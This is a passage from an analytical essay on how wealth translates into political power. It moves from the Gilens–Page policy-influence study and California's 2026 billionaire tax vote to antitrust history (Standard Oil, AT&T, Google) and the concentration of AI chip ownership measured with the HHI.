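The outcome is 1 if the change happened and 0 if it didn't. Gilens and Page rescaled the three influences to run from 0 to 1, so each coefficient b is roughly how much the chance of a change rises as that group moves from its lowest to highest level of support.

| | Coefficient when tested alone | Coefficient when tested together |
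|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Gilens and Page found that when proposals had the same support from elites and interest groups, support from average citizens made almost no difference to whether a proposal was adopted. They concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence. Average citizens look influential when tested alone because they usually agree with the affluent (the correlation between the two groups' preferences is 0.78).

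Even the affluent were better at stopping changes than at getting them. The government adopted about 18 percent of the proposals that one in five affluent people favoured and 45 percent of those that four in five favoured, so most of the changes they strongly supported still failed.

These elites are people at the 90th percentile of income, whose households earned about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. That would include many engineers and couples who both teach. According to INET's *Affluent Authoritarianism*, an article by the political scientist Thomas Ferguson, Gilens and Page thought this group's views might stand in for those of much richer people. Ordinary polls, like ordinary wealth surveys, reach too few very rich people to check this. Page and two colleagues surveyed wealthy people around Chicago, but only 83 took part.

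### The critics

Peter Enns argued in 2015 that even if politicians listen only to the affluent, they will mostly do what the middle class wants, because the two groups tend to rank policies in a similar order.

In *When Do the Rich Win?*, J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of the rich and of the middle class took the same side on about 90 percent of the 1,779 questions. On the 185 where they differed, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle class 47 percent. With so few cases, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

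Omar Bashir (2015) tested the regression on simulated data in which average citizens did have influence, and found that it tended to underestimate their influence by a wide margin. When two groups agree as often as these do, a regression has little information with which to separate their influence. He also noted that the model explained only around 7 percent of the variation in outcomes.

Gilens and Page replied in 2016 that people who get what they want only because the rich want it too have no power of their own. They also objected to comparing win rates, since many of the disputed questions involved only small differences, such as 51 percent support in one group and 49 percent in the other. Another problem with win rates is that the government adopted only about a third of the proposals, so a group that opposed all of them would have "won" about two thirds of the time without influencing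 anybody.

Gilens and Page make the stronger argument about coincidence, but their critics are right that the near-zero coefficient for average citizens is uncertain. Its standard error is 0.08, which gives a 95 percent range of about −0.13 to 0.19. Average citizens could therefore have some influence, though probably much less than the affluent. The objection that the model explains little of the variation in outcomes is weaker, because elite support can more than double a proposal's chances even when other factors decide most outcomes.

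Shawn McGuire and Charles Delahunt later reanalysed the same data with random forests, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees and can detect patterns a simple regression would miss. They trained the model on some of the proposals and tested it on the rest. INET reports that the model reached about 70 percent balanced accuracy using only the policy area, the preferences of the affluent and the positions of as few as 14 interest groups. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates for proposals that passed and proposals that failed, so predicting failure every time would score 50 percent. Adding the preferences of less affluent people made the predictions slightly worse.

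Ferguson sees this as strong support for Gilens and Page. It shows that their finding didn't depend on one kind of regression. But prediction can't establish who has influence, because if two groups nearly always agree, a model can predict outcomes from the views of just one of them, whichever group politicians listen to. Any flaws in the data also carry over to McGuire and Delahunt's analysis. Ferguson complains that the list of interest groups left out the Business Roundtable, one of the most important business lobbies, and that individual companies do most of the lobbying and donating in big policy fights.

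A useful measure would be how often the rich and the middle class disagree. Politicians who follow the affluent do little harm to the middle class while the two groups agree on nine questions out of ten. The groups could disagree more often if AI made owners less dependent on other people's work. For example, someone who lives on dividends from AI companies would probably disagree with someone who has lost a job to AI about how heavily to tax those companies. The middle class would then lose far more often, even if politicians listened to the affluent no more than before.

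Polls could detect such a split within months, but a study of actual policy takes much longer. Gilens and Page had to allow four years for each outcome, and their article appeared 12 years after their last survey question.

A more recent way to measure effect is to look at court decisions. Rogelberg reports that Prat and his colleagues studied how Supreme Court justices voted in cases that affected the wealthy. In 1953 justices appointed by Republicans and Democrats voted almost identically. By 2022 the Republican appointees took the side that favoured the wealthy 70 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for the Democratic appointees. These figures show who benefits from the votes, but not whether wealth influenced them, since the justices may simply have been applying legal theories they believed in.

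### Do bigger companies lobby more?

In standard theory, a merger can increase or reduce lobbying. Suppose a new rule would be worth $6 million to each of two rivals, and the lobbying needed to get it costs $10 million. Neither would pay for it alone, but a merged company would, because it would gain $12 million. On the other hand, two companies that had been lobbying against each other would stop after merging, and two that had been lobbying for the same thing could share their lobbyists.

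In *Political Power and Market Power*, Bo Cowgill, Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti tested whether mergers between American listed companies from 1999 to 2017 increased political spending. They compared the merged companies' spending with what the separate companies had spent before. Lobbying rose after mergers, but the evidence for a rise in campaign contributions was weaker. Companies choose when to merge, so some might have merged and lobbied more for the same reason, such as a coming change in regulation. Still, the finding suggests that a merger can do political harm that antitrust agencies miss when they look only at its effect on market concentration, as measured by the HHI.

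Zingales calls the feedback between money and political power a "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family that came to rule Florence. In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017), he argues that it isn't inevitable, because companies with opposing interests can hold each other back, and an independent press and limits on campaign money can also restrain them.

In the 2026 midterms, supporters of OpenAI and Anthropic paid for rival campaigns on AI regulation. This kind of rivalry limits the industry's political influence only where the companies disagree. If the government proposed a heavy tax on all AI profits, nobody in the industry would have a financial reason to campaign for it.

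### California's billionaire tax

In November 2026 Californians voted on Proposition 40, a one-time tax of 5 percent on the wealth of billionaires who had lived in the state on 1 January. A healthcare workers' union proposed it, mainly to replace lost federal health funding. Hong (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley's richest outspent supporters more than 10 to one* that opponents put in $378.4 million, including money for two rival measures, Propositions 41 and 42. Supporters raised $33.5 million. Sergey Brin gave about $102 million to the main opposition committee, three times what supporters raised. The tax lost by 52.8 to 47.2 percent, and Hong reports that voters also passed Proposition 42, which bans future wealth taxes.

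The polls shifted against the tax, as one would expect if the money had swayed voters. NBC Palm Springs' *California Voters Divided on Propositions 39 and 40, New Poll Finds* (2026) reports that an August Berkeley poll found 48 percent of voters for the tax and 41 percent against it. Main Street Independent's *PPIC poll shows 52% of likely voters opposing Proposition 40* (2026) reports that the Public Policy Institute of California found likely voters in favour by 52 to 46 percent in early September and against by the same margin in mid-October. The tax would have passed if 3 percent of voters had switched sides in the final vote.

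But there are other explanations. Support for ballot measures often falls as the vote approaches, because people who are unsure tend to vote no. LAist's *California billionaires tax has slim lead in new poll* (2026) reports that voters in the September poll were also leaning towards two measures that could cancel the tax, so their support for it wasn't very firm. Many of the tax's opponents weren't billionaires. Governor Gavin Newsom campaigned against it, and *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked* (Hwang, 2026) lists Planned Parenthood and the state's largest teachers' union among his allies on the issue. And in Texas, the Senate candidate Musk had backed with $200 million lost on the same day.

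To measure the money's power with Dahl's formula, we would need to know:

P(tax fails, if opponents spend $378 million) − P(tax fails, if they don't)

We know only that the tax failed after they spent the money. Their power over the outcome was zero if the tax was certain to fail anyway, and close to 1 if it would otherwise have been certain to pass. Researchers could narrow this range by comparing neighbouring towns that received different amounts of television advertising because they were in different broadcast areas. Jörg Spenkuch and David Toniatti did this for presidential elections and found that extra advertising by one side slightly raised its share of the vote. Voters may be easier to persuade about an unfamiliar tax than about a presidential candidate.

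Brin had a good reason to donate even if his money was unlikely to matter. Fortune estimated that the tax could cost him about $13 billion. At that cost, his $102 million was worth spending if it cut the tax's chance of passing by at least 0.8 percentage points. No study of a single election could detect an effect that small, so researchers may never find out whether a billionaire's political spending worked, even when there was good reason for it.

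The billionaires also had some influence that didn't depend on donations. California's budget relies heavily on income tax from its richest residents. ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026) reports that Brin and Larry Page had started cutting ties with the state before the vote. Newsom's main argument was that the tax would drive rich people and their businesses away. If he was right, the billionaires could pressure the state just by being able to leave.

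### When a government depends on AI investment

In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom made a similar argument about business in general. Governments need companies to invest, because voters punish leaders when jobs disappear. Officials therefore try to keep companies happy even if nobody lobbies them.

Amodei's worry about data centres and American growth is a national version of this. He sees signs of it in the companies' unwillingness to criticise the government and in the government's hostility to AI regulation. He runs one of the companies that want more regulation, but economists can measure the dependence he describes.

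The usual approach is to calculate how much of a country's growth comes from AI investment:

contribution to growth ≈ AI investment's share of GDP × its growth rate

If AI investment is 2 percent of GDP and grows by 50 percent in a year, it adds 1 percentage point to GDP growth. If the economy grows by 2.5 percent, that is 40 percent of the growth. But if half of the extra spending goes on imported chips, that half adds nothing to domestic output, and the contribution falls to 20 percent.

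The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software was about 4 percent of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of GDP growth. His figure covers more than AI and doesn't subtract imports. Furman cautioned that without this investment, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, so other industries would have grown more.

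AI investment's contribution to growth is a poor measure of how much the government depends on it. If investment stayed very high but stopped rising, its contribution would drop to zero, although the government would have just as much to lose. A better measure is the loss if investment fell by half. In the example above, the direct loss would be 1 percent of GDP before allowing for imports, and the government would also lose tax revenue from the companies, their workers and their shareholders. A full estimate would add the effect of lower share prices on consumer spending.

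The threat to withdraw also has to be credible. A company that can build its next data centre in another country has more leverage than one that needs American chips, electricity and permits. So a useful measure would combine the size of the potential loss with how easily the companies could go elsewhere. Researchers could then test whether officials give way more often when both are high. American states would suit such a test because some depend on data centres far more than others.

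Dependence doesn't always lead to obedience. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. But those voters would have had to live near the buildings, while much of the economic growth would have gone to people elsewhere. A president who is judged on the national economy may find it much harder to say no.

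## How long did trust-busting take, and what set it off?

The United States has twice broken up a company that much of the country relied on: Standard Oil in 1911 and the telephone monopoly AT&T in 1984. Both times, more than 30 years passed between the first clear sign of dominance and the break-up.

Rockefeller and four partners founded the Standard Oil Company of Ohio in 1870. Over the next decade its share of the American petroleum industry rose from about 4 percent to 90 percent, according to *The Problem of Bigness* (Lamoreaux 2019). Much of this growth came from secret deals with railroads. In 1872 the railroads planned to give a chosen group of refiners a discount on their own oil shipments, plus a payment for oil that their competitors shipped. Oil producers stopped the plan within months, but while it still looked likely, Rockefeller's rivals had good reason to sell. In the first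 three months of 1872 he bought out, shut down or bankrupted 22 of his 26 competitors in Cleveland, according to the Library of Congress. Standard was then large enough to demand its own discounts, which helped it acquire most of the remaining refiners.

Ohio did not let one company own shares in another, so in 1882 Standard Oil's lawyers created a trust. Shareholders in the various oil companies handed their shares to a board of trustees, who voted on their behalf. Ohio's attorney general, David Watson, sued to dissolve Standard Oil of Ohio for joining the trust. The Republican organiser Mark Hanna warned him in a letter that the lawsuit was "a great mistake" for a man in line for political promotion. Watson won in 1892, but the court only ordered the company to leave the trust. Standard moved its legal home to New Jersey, which had just legalised holding companies, and the same people stayed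 in charge.

The Sherman Act of 1890 banned monopolising and agreements in restraint of trade, but the federal government didn't use it against Standard Oil until November 1906. The government won in a lower court in 1909 and in the Supreme Court in May 1911, and Standard split into 34 companies.

Standard's share of refining had already fallen to about 70 percent by 1906 and 64 percent by 1911, as new oil fields opened in Texas and competitors such as Gulf and Texaco grew. Some estimates put it near 90 percent in 1904, partly because they count different products or stages of the business. Rockefeller's fortune peaked only after the break-up, so his wealth and Standard's market share moved in opposite directions.

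### Who demanded action?

Lamoreaux writes that critics objected to how Standard Oil treated its competitors and feared that its wealth would corrupt politics. High prices had little to do with the backlash. Refined oil fell from about 25 cents a gallon to under 10 cents during the 1870s, much faster than prices in general. Independent oil producers and refiners complained about the railroad discounts. Farmers, who depended on railroads to sell their crops, campaigned against both railroads and trusts. Senator John Sherman argued that a people who would not endure a king in politics should not endure one over the necessities of life. More than a dozen states passed antitrust laws before Congress did.

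The government could lose an antitrust case even against a company with a very high market share. In 1895 the Supreme Court rejected its case against the sugar trust, which had about 98 percent of American sugar refining, because the Court considered refining to be manufacturing rather than interstate commerce. A wave of mergers followed, and between 1896 and 1904 about 1,800 companies disappeared into nearly 160 combinations. Lamoreaux estimates that about a third of these combinations started with more than 70 percent of their markets.

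Theodore Roosevelt changed the politics of trust-busting after he became president in 1901. In 1902 his government sued Northern Securities, a holding company that J. P. Morgan and two railway magnates had set up to combine competing railways in the Northwest. The Supreme Court ruled against the company in 1904 by five votes to four. The decision mattered for Standard because Standard had also become a holding company. The journalist Ida Tarbell, whose father had been one of the independent oil producers, published a 19-part history of Standard in *McClure's* magazine from 1902 to 1904. Roosevelt also persuaded Congress to create a Bureau of Corporations to investigate big companies, partly by releasing a telegram in which Standard's executives lobbied against it. The Bureau reported that Standard was still receiving what amounted to secret discounts long after Congress had outlawed them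 in 1887.

People cited Standard Oil's market share throughout these arguments, but no law set a share at which the government had to sue. There is also little sign that any estimate of Rockefeller's fortune affected the timing. In the 1911 decision, Chief Justice Edward White treated the company's size as grounds for suspecting that it intended to monopolise, and looked for confirmation in how it had driven out competitors. This approach became known as the rule of reason.

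The Bureau of Corporations did rely on figures in its 1905 report on the big meatpackers, whom many people suspected of fixing prices, and the result was a fiasco. Its investigators collected data on revenues and costs and concluded that prices were reasonable and profits not excessive. They did not examine how the three largest packers used a company they jointly owned to keep prices steady. The report caused an outcry and damaged a criminal case against the packers, because a court would not let prosecutors use the Bureau's data. Even accurate figures on prices and profits could not show whether the packers were colluding or bullying smaller businesses.

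### From warning to remedy

Each duration in the table runs from when a company's market share had reached about 80 percent to when a break-up or court order took effect. The starting dates are approximate.

| Company | First high reading | Decisive federal suit | Remedy | Years to suit | Years to remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | About 1880: 90% of the oil industry | 1906 | 1911: break-up | 26 | 31 |
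| AT&T | 1939: 83% of telephones | 1974 | 1984: break-up | 35 | 45 |
| Microsoft | About 1990: over 90% of PC operating systems | 1998 | 2002: limits on conduct | 8 | 12 |
| Google (search) | 2009: 80% of searches | 2020 | 2025: limits on conduct, under appeal | 11 | 16 |

The four cases took 104 years in total, and 80 of those years passed before the government filed the decisive suit in each case. Litigation and remedies took between four and ten years per case. Suing earlier would therefore have saved more time than speeding up the courts.

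But officials often knew about the problem long before they sued. In 2012, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, encouraged the commissioners to sue Google over several practices, but the commissioners closed the inquiry the next year. The government had also sued AT&T in 1949, then settled in 1956 without breaking it up. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, write that regulators had spent more than 60 years trying to create competition by regulating AT&T's conduct. A judge ordered Microsoft's break-up, but an appeals court threw the order out.

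Complaints from competitors, rather than statistics, prompted the 1974 suit against AT&T and had helped prompt the earlier action against Standard Oil. Rivals are often the first to notice when a company shuts them out. But they also have an interest in exaggerating, and a company that has already bought most of its rivals leaves fewer to complain.

The table makes governments look quicker than they usually are, because it leaves out dominant companies that were never sued or that won in court.

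### How big is too big?

Morgan created US Steel in 1901, and it made about two thirds of American steel. The government sued in 1911, and the Supreme Court ruled for the company four to three in 1920. The majority said size alone was not an offence. US Steel's share had fallen to about half, and the majority thought the company had needed its competitors' cooperation to control prices.

The appeals court judge Learned Hand came closest to setting a threshold. In a 1945 decision against the aluminium company Alcoa, he wrote that 90 percent of a market was enough for a monopoly, that it was doubtful whether 60 or 64 percent would be, and that 33 percent certainly was not. The 33, 64 and 90 percent figures came from different ways of calculating Alcoa's own share. It was about 33 percent counting recycled aluminium as part of the market and leaving out the metal that Alcoa processed in its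 own factories. Including that metal raised the share to 64 percent. Hand included it and also excluded recycled aluminium, which raised the share to over 90 percent.

Standard Oil's 64 percent share in 1911 would have been a doubtful case of monopoly by Hand's standard. Lamoreaux criticises Hand's decision, arguing that it condemned Alcoa for being big and successful. Hand accepted that Alcoa might have won its position fairly, but he faulted it for repeatedly expanding its capacity before anyone else could enter the market. The government then created competition mainly by selling two rivals, Reynolds and Kaiser, aluminium plants it had built during the war.

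Delay can also make a case fail. The government sued IBM in 1969 for monopolising computers and dropped the suit in 1982, by which time personal computers were changing the industry. In December 2020 the FTC sued Facebook, now Meta, over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. Judge James Boasberg ruled against the agency in November 2025. He held that the FTC had to prove Meta was a monopolist now, whatever had been true earlier, and that TikTok and YouTube competed with Meta. Meta's appeal brief, quoted in MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026), states that friends' posts now make up less than 15 percent of posts in Facebook's news feed and 5 percent in Instagram's. If so, the market the FTC wanted to protect had become a small part of what Meta's users look at.

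### Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple in December 2026

By late 2026 the American agencies were "0-3" in their attempts to break up big technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. They failed once against Meta and twice against Google, although the government proved an illegal monopoly in both Google cases.

In the search case, Judge Amit Mehta ruled against Google in 2024 but refused in September 2025 to make it sell its Chrome browser. He banned exclusive distribution deals for Google's search engine, its browser and its AI app, Gemini, but Google may still pay Apple and others to make its search engine the default. A group of states wants the appeals court to ban those payments too, arguing that Google is otherwise "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To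 Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The Justice Department and Google have both appealed, and they asked the court to hear them as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

The other Google case concerns the technology that places advertisements on websites. On 2 September 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema refused to make Google sell any of it (ABC News, *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business but spares it*, 2026). Google must instead let competing ad exchanges connect to its system on the same terms as its own exchange. The order lasts six years, although the government had asked for 15 (Montoya, *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, 2026). The European Commission disagrees with this approach and says that only a sale of part of the business would fix the same conduct (Constantin, *A US court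 says Google keeps its ad exchange*, 2026).

The FTC is also trying to revive its lawsuit against Meta (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026). Its 2023 lawsuit against Amazon is due for trial on 29 March 2027 (Rhodes, *Price Fixing*, 2026). The Justice Department sued Apple in 2024, and that case has not yet gone to trial.

All four companies develop AI, but none of these five suits challenges their positions in AI models or chips. AI has helped Google avoid a break-up. Montoya, who favoured a break-up, reports that Brinkema counted AI's potential to disrupt web advertising as a reason not to order a sale, much as Mehta had considered AI a challenge to Google's search engine. The judges had a point, since ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of users without court intervention. But Google is also a leading AI developer, so it could keep its old monopolies because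 of competition from AI and then come to dominate AI as well.

The court orders did not worry investors. ABC News reports that shares of Google's parent company, Alphabet, rose 45 percent in the year after the search ruling, adding $1.3 trillion to its value. If Larry Page and Sergey Brin together still owned roughly 12 percent of the equity, they gained about $156 billion. Enthusiasm about AI probably explains much of the rise. Still, like Rockefeller, the founders became much richer after their company lost an antitrust case.

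### Did the suits and break-ups work?

AT&T's Bell System had more than 85 percent of local telephone service, 85 percent of long-distance service and 82 percent of the telephone equipment market. It employed a million people, about 1.1 percent of American workers. The government sued in 1974, accusing AT&T of using its local networks to shut out competitors in long-distance calls and equipment. AT&T settled in January 1982, agreeing to give up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent businesses on 1 January 1984.

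Watzinger and Schnitzer tested whether the break-up increased innovation, which they measured by counting patents. They compared technologies in which Bell had been active with similar technologies in which it had not:

effect = change in patents in Bell's fields − change in patents in the comparison fields

Patents in Bell's fields rose by 19 percent relative to the other fields, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 7 to 31 percent. This was 1,065 extra patents a year, or 2.6 percent of all American patents granted to US inventors. Bell's own patenting fell by about 24 percent, but the number of its most important inventions did not fall. The local companies also began to buy more of their equipment elsewhere. In 1982 the Bell System bought 92 percent of its equipment from its own manufacturer, and by 1986 the share had fallen to 58 percent.

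Telecommunications might have boomed even without the break-up, since digital switching and mobile phones were arriving at about the same time. Watzinger and Schnitzer reduce this uncertainty by choosing comparison technologies from the same narrow branches of engineering. They also find that research spending in the industry jumped after the break-up.

Watzinger and Schnitzer's second test, on Standard Oil, is weaker. Oil-related patents rose by 14.9 percent relative to other patents after 1911. But the records from before 1910 are poor, so they identified oil-related fields by looking for the word "oil" in patents from 1931 to 1940. This method favours fields that grew after the break-up for any reason, and the spread of cars also gave inventors a much stronger incentive to work on oil.

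The milder remedy of 1956, which forced AT&T to license its existing patents for free, had a narrower effect. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) found that other inventors built on those patents more in fields outside telecommunications. Within telecommunications, AT&T still controlled the network that competitors had to connect to.

Break-ups are too rare to support firm conclusions, but ordinary antitrust suits are common. In *Antitrust Enforcement Increases Economic Activity*, Babina, Barkai and colleagues (2024) collected all 3,055 suits that the Justice Department brought between 1971 and 2018. For suits over past misconduct in local industries, they compared each industry with the same industry in other states. If the department sued concrete companies in one state, for example, they used the concrete industry in other states to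 estimate what would have happened without the suit. Employment in the targeted industries rose by 5.4 percent and the number of new businesses by 4.1 percent, and the gains lasted.

Babina and colleagues also found that labour's share of income rose in these industries. Sales rose proportionally less than employment, which they take as a sign that output grew while prices fell, although they could not measure output and prices separately. This is good evidence that antitrust suits can shift income towards workers. It is less informative about whether a suit can weaken a company as large and politically powerful as Google, because a local industry is much smaller.

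None of these studies measures political power or shows that a break-up lasts. Exxon and Mobil, two of the companies that emerged from Standard Oil, merged in 1999. Most of the seven local telephone companies split from Bell are now part of AT&T or Verizon. But no single company has regained Standard's share of American refining or Bell's share of telephone service.

### Would competition have done the job anyway?

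Standard Oil lost about a quarter of the market before the Supreme Court broke it up, and many other giants of the period did worse. Lamoreaux cites Shaw Livermore's study of 136 mergers that were powerful enough to influence their markets when they began. By 1932, 37 percent had failed completely and only 44 percent counted as successes. When the merged companies raised prices, new competitors usually appeared. Critics worried about Walmart in the 2000s and, in the 2010s, about Amazon, which had taken some of Walmart's business. The International Center for Law & Economics, in *big techs big time big scale problem*, argues that companies from Standard Oil to Google have drawn hostility for their size rather than their technology or business models.

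That is a poor description of the case against Standard, whose secret discounts were the main complaint. Competition also reduced its share slowly, by about 0.8 percentage points a year between 1880 and 1911. At that rate, Standard would have kept more than half of the market until around 1928, nearly 50 years after it became dominant.

Competition may also have become less effective against big companies as they gained experience. Richard Edwards found that two thirds of the 100 largest companies of 1903 had closed or shrunk within two decades. Of the 100 largest in 1919, over 90 percent had at least kept the real value of their assets half a century later. Lamoreaux explains that the survivors had learned to protect themselves through advertising, research and control of their suppliers. Edwards's figures don't prove that the later companies stayed dominant, because a company can keep its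 assets and still lose market share in a growing economy. But they make it risky to assume that a leading company will decline because many of the early trusts did.

Antitrust law can also help competition. Google launched Chrome in 2008, after Microsoft had settled its antitrust case, and ten years later Chrome had 63 percent of the world's browser market. Lamoreaux asks whether Chrome would have done so well if the case had not made Microsoft more cautious, a question nobody can answer.

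Lamoreaux credits the early antitrust system with reducing people's fear of big business for a long period. In one study she cites, the share of newspaper mentions of monopoly that were unfavourable fell from about 75 percent in the late nineteenth century to just over 50 percent from the 1920s on. She thinks the system worked because it judged companies by their conduct, and that officials later went wrong by focusing first on size and then on harm to consumers. Her explanation is plausible, but companies' public relations and the prosperity of the 1920s could also have made people less hostile.

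### Laws for conduct, politics and fortunes

Congress also responded to concentrated power with the Clayton Act of 1914, which banned mergers that would substantially reduce competition and practices such as forcing customers who want one product to buy another. The act also stopped people from serving as directors of competing companies in some cases, a concern that the Pujo Committee had raised. In the same year, Congress created the FTC to police "unfair methods of competition". Like the Sherman Act, these laws dealt with how companies behaved in markets and did not limit how rich a person could become.

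The Tillman Act of 1907 banned corporate contributions to national election campaigns. It followed a scandal in which large insurance companies had spent their members' money lobbying to weaken those members' protections. By the end of 1908, 19 states had similar laws. But the Tillman Act still allowed a company's owners to donate their own money.

Only taxes dealt with fortunes directly, and at first they were too low to matter much. The 1913 income tax had a top rate of 7 percent. If Rockefeller's $900 million had earned 5 percent a year, all taxed at the top rate, he would have owed about $3 million a year, or 0.35 percent of his fortune. Congress raised the top rate to 77 percent in 1918, which on the same assumptions would have taken almost 4 percent of his fortune a year. It did so to pay for the First World War, not because anyone's wealth had passed a threshold.

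The federal estate tax began in 1916, with a top rate of 10 percent that soon rose. Congress did not pass a lasting gift tax until 1932, and by then Rockefeller had given most of his money to his son and his foundations.

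## Which AI measures move before wealth does?

A government that wants to respond to AI faster than Congress responded to Rockefeller needs measures that change before fortunes do. Chips are the obvious candidate, because a company has to buy or rent them and train a more capable model on them before it can earn money from it.

Share prices complicate this, because investors watch the chips too. A share is worth what people expect the company to earn, discounted for the wait. Suppose investors come to believe that a company with no profits will earn $10 billion a year, starting in five years. If they want a 10 percent return, the company is worth:

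($10 billion ÷ 0.10) ÷ 1.10⁴ = $68 billion

The founder's fortune jumps on the day investors raise their expectations, five years before the company's first profit and perhaps before it has installed any chips. Larry Ellison's overnight gain in 2025 came mainly from contracts that Oracle had signed but not yet fulfilled.

Chips and capabilities can still give earlier warning when investors don't know about them, as with a secret model. They also matter when the power they bring earns no profit, as in a military coup.

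### Who owns the compute?

The best public estimates of who has bought the world's leading AI chips come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) combines chipmakers' sales, company accounts and analysts' estimates to work out who had bought these chips by the end of 2025. It counts them in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's maximum speed with that of Nvidia's H100, so a million of Google's seventh-generation chips count as 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI warns that the conversion is approximate because chips also differ in memory and software.

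The table combines company totals from Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) with usage estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Amounts are in millions of H100-equivalents, and shares assume a world total of 20 million.

| | Compute it owns | Share of world total | Compute its frontier AI lab uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% | 1.6 |
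| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17% | No estimate |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 13% | No estimate |
| Meta | 2.3 | 11% | 1.0 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5% | No frontier lab |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 0.6 | 3% | 0.6 |
| Chinese companies combined | Just over 1.0 | 5% | No estimate |
| OpenAI | Very little | – | 1.7 |
| Anthropic | Very little | – | 1.2 |

The five largest American owners had 71 percent of the world's AI compute, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Stead and Hobbs write that three companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, control over two thirds of it. By Epoch AI's estimates, those three own about 55 percent, and the share reaches two thirds only when Meta is included.

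Squaring the shares of the six companies that own chips gives an HHI of:

25² + 17² + 13² + 11² + 5² + 3² ≈ 1,240

The other owners would add at most about 130 points to the HHI if none is bigger than Oracle. So AI compute is about as concentrated as a market with eight equal companies, well below the American agencies' threshold of 1,800. If we group owners by nationality instead, American companies have at least 74 percent of the compute and the HHI is at least 5,500.

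These shares are too uncertain for a precise threshold. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated the world total by about 5 percent, enough to move Google across a 25 percent threshold. The original estimates also left out chips smuggled into China, and the current ones still leave out computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

A country's share of compute also doesn't closely match its output of models. *Artificial Intelligence* reports that Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in a 2025 sample and American ones 68, although Chinese companies owned only about a twentieth of the compute. This count gives the best model the same weight as the hundredth best, so it may understate the American lead. But it shows that a small share of compute can support many competitive models.

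### Owning, renting and using

OpenAI and Anthropic would barely appear in a ranking of chip owners because they rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented chips to the cloud company. The renter decides what the chips do during the lease, but the owner can raise the price or find another customer when it ends.

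A measure of who owns AI chips can miss a large change in who uses them. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Colossus 1 alone was about half of the compute xAI had been using at the end of 2025. xAI still owned the chips, but a competitor was now running its own models on them.

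Ownership figures also overstate how much compute goes into frontier AI. Google's cloud customers use about half of its AI compute. Google uses a lot of the rest, and Meta a lot of its own, to choose which advertisements and posts to show. The five labs in the table together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 percent of the roughly 16 million probably running at the time. New chips take months to install, so some of the chips that companies owned were not yet running.

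OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for 18 percent of those running chips, but their use is growing faster than the total. Epoch AI works through an example in which two labs start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples:

labs' share after t years = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

They would have 40 percent after about two and a half years and over 80 percent after five. Berle and Means used the same arithmetic to predict that 200 corporations would absorb American industry, and this projection could fail for the same reason. Spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, so it can't keep growing at this rate unless the whole economy grows faster. Still, the labs' growth rates are a useful warning sign because they can show a shift before ownership or profits do. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated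 that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

### Chokepoints behind the chips

Concentration is much higher among the companies that make the chips. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia had 83 percent of AI chip sales by value in the first quarter of 2026, which implies an HHI of at least 6,889. They also note that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. *Artificial Intelligence* calculates the index for other stages of the supply chain, as of July 2026:

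| Stage | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models, on one platform | 19% (largest provider) | 1,150 |
| Cloud services | 63% (top three) | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (largest company) | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | 100% (the Dutch company ASML) | 10,000 |

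The figure for models comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. The figure excludes people who use ChatGPT directly, so it probably understates concentration.

ASML's score is already at its maximum, so it can't warn of anything new. A monopoly at one stage doesn't let a company take over the other stages. ASML depends on customers such as TSMC, and the Dutch government controls where it can sell its best machines. These stages are probably more useful as places where governments can intervene than as signs that a private company is becoming dangerous.

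A supplier's markup can badly understate its power. *Artificial Intelligence* points out that when the price of an input rises, the cost of the final product rises only in proportion to the input's share of that cost:

% rise in product cost = input's share of cost × % rise in input price

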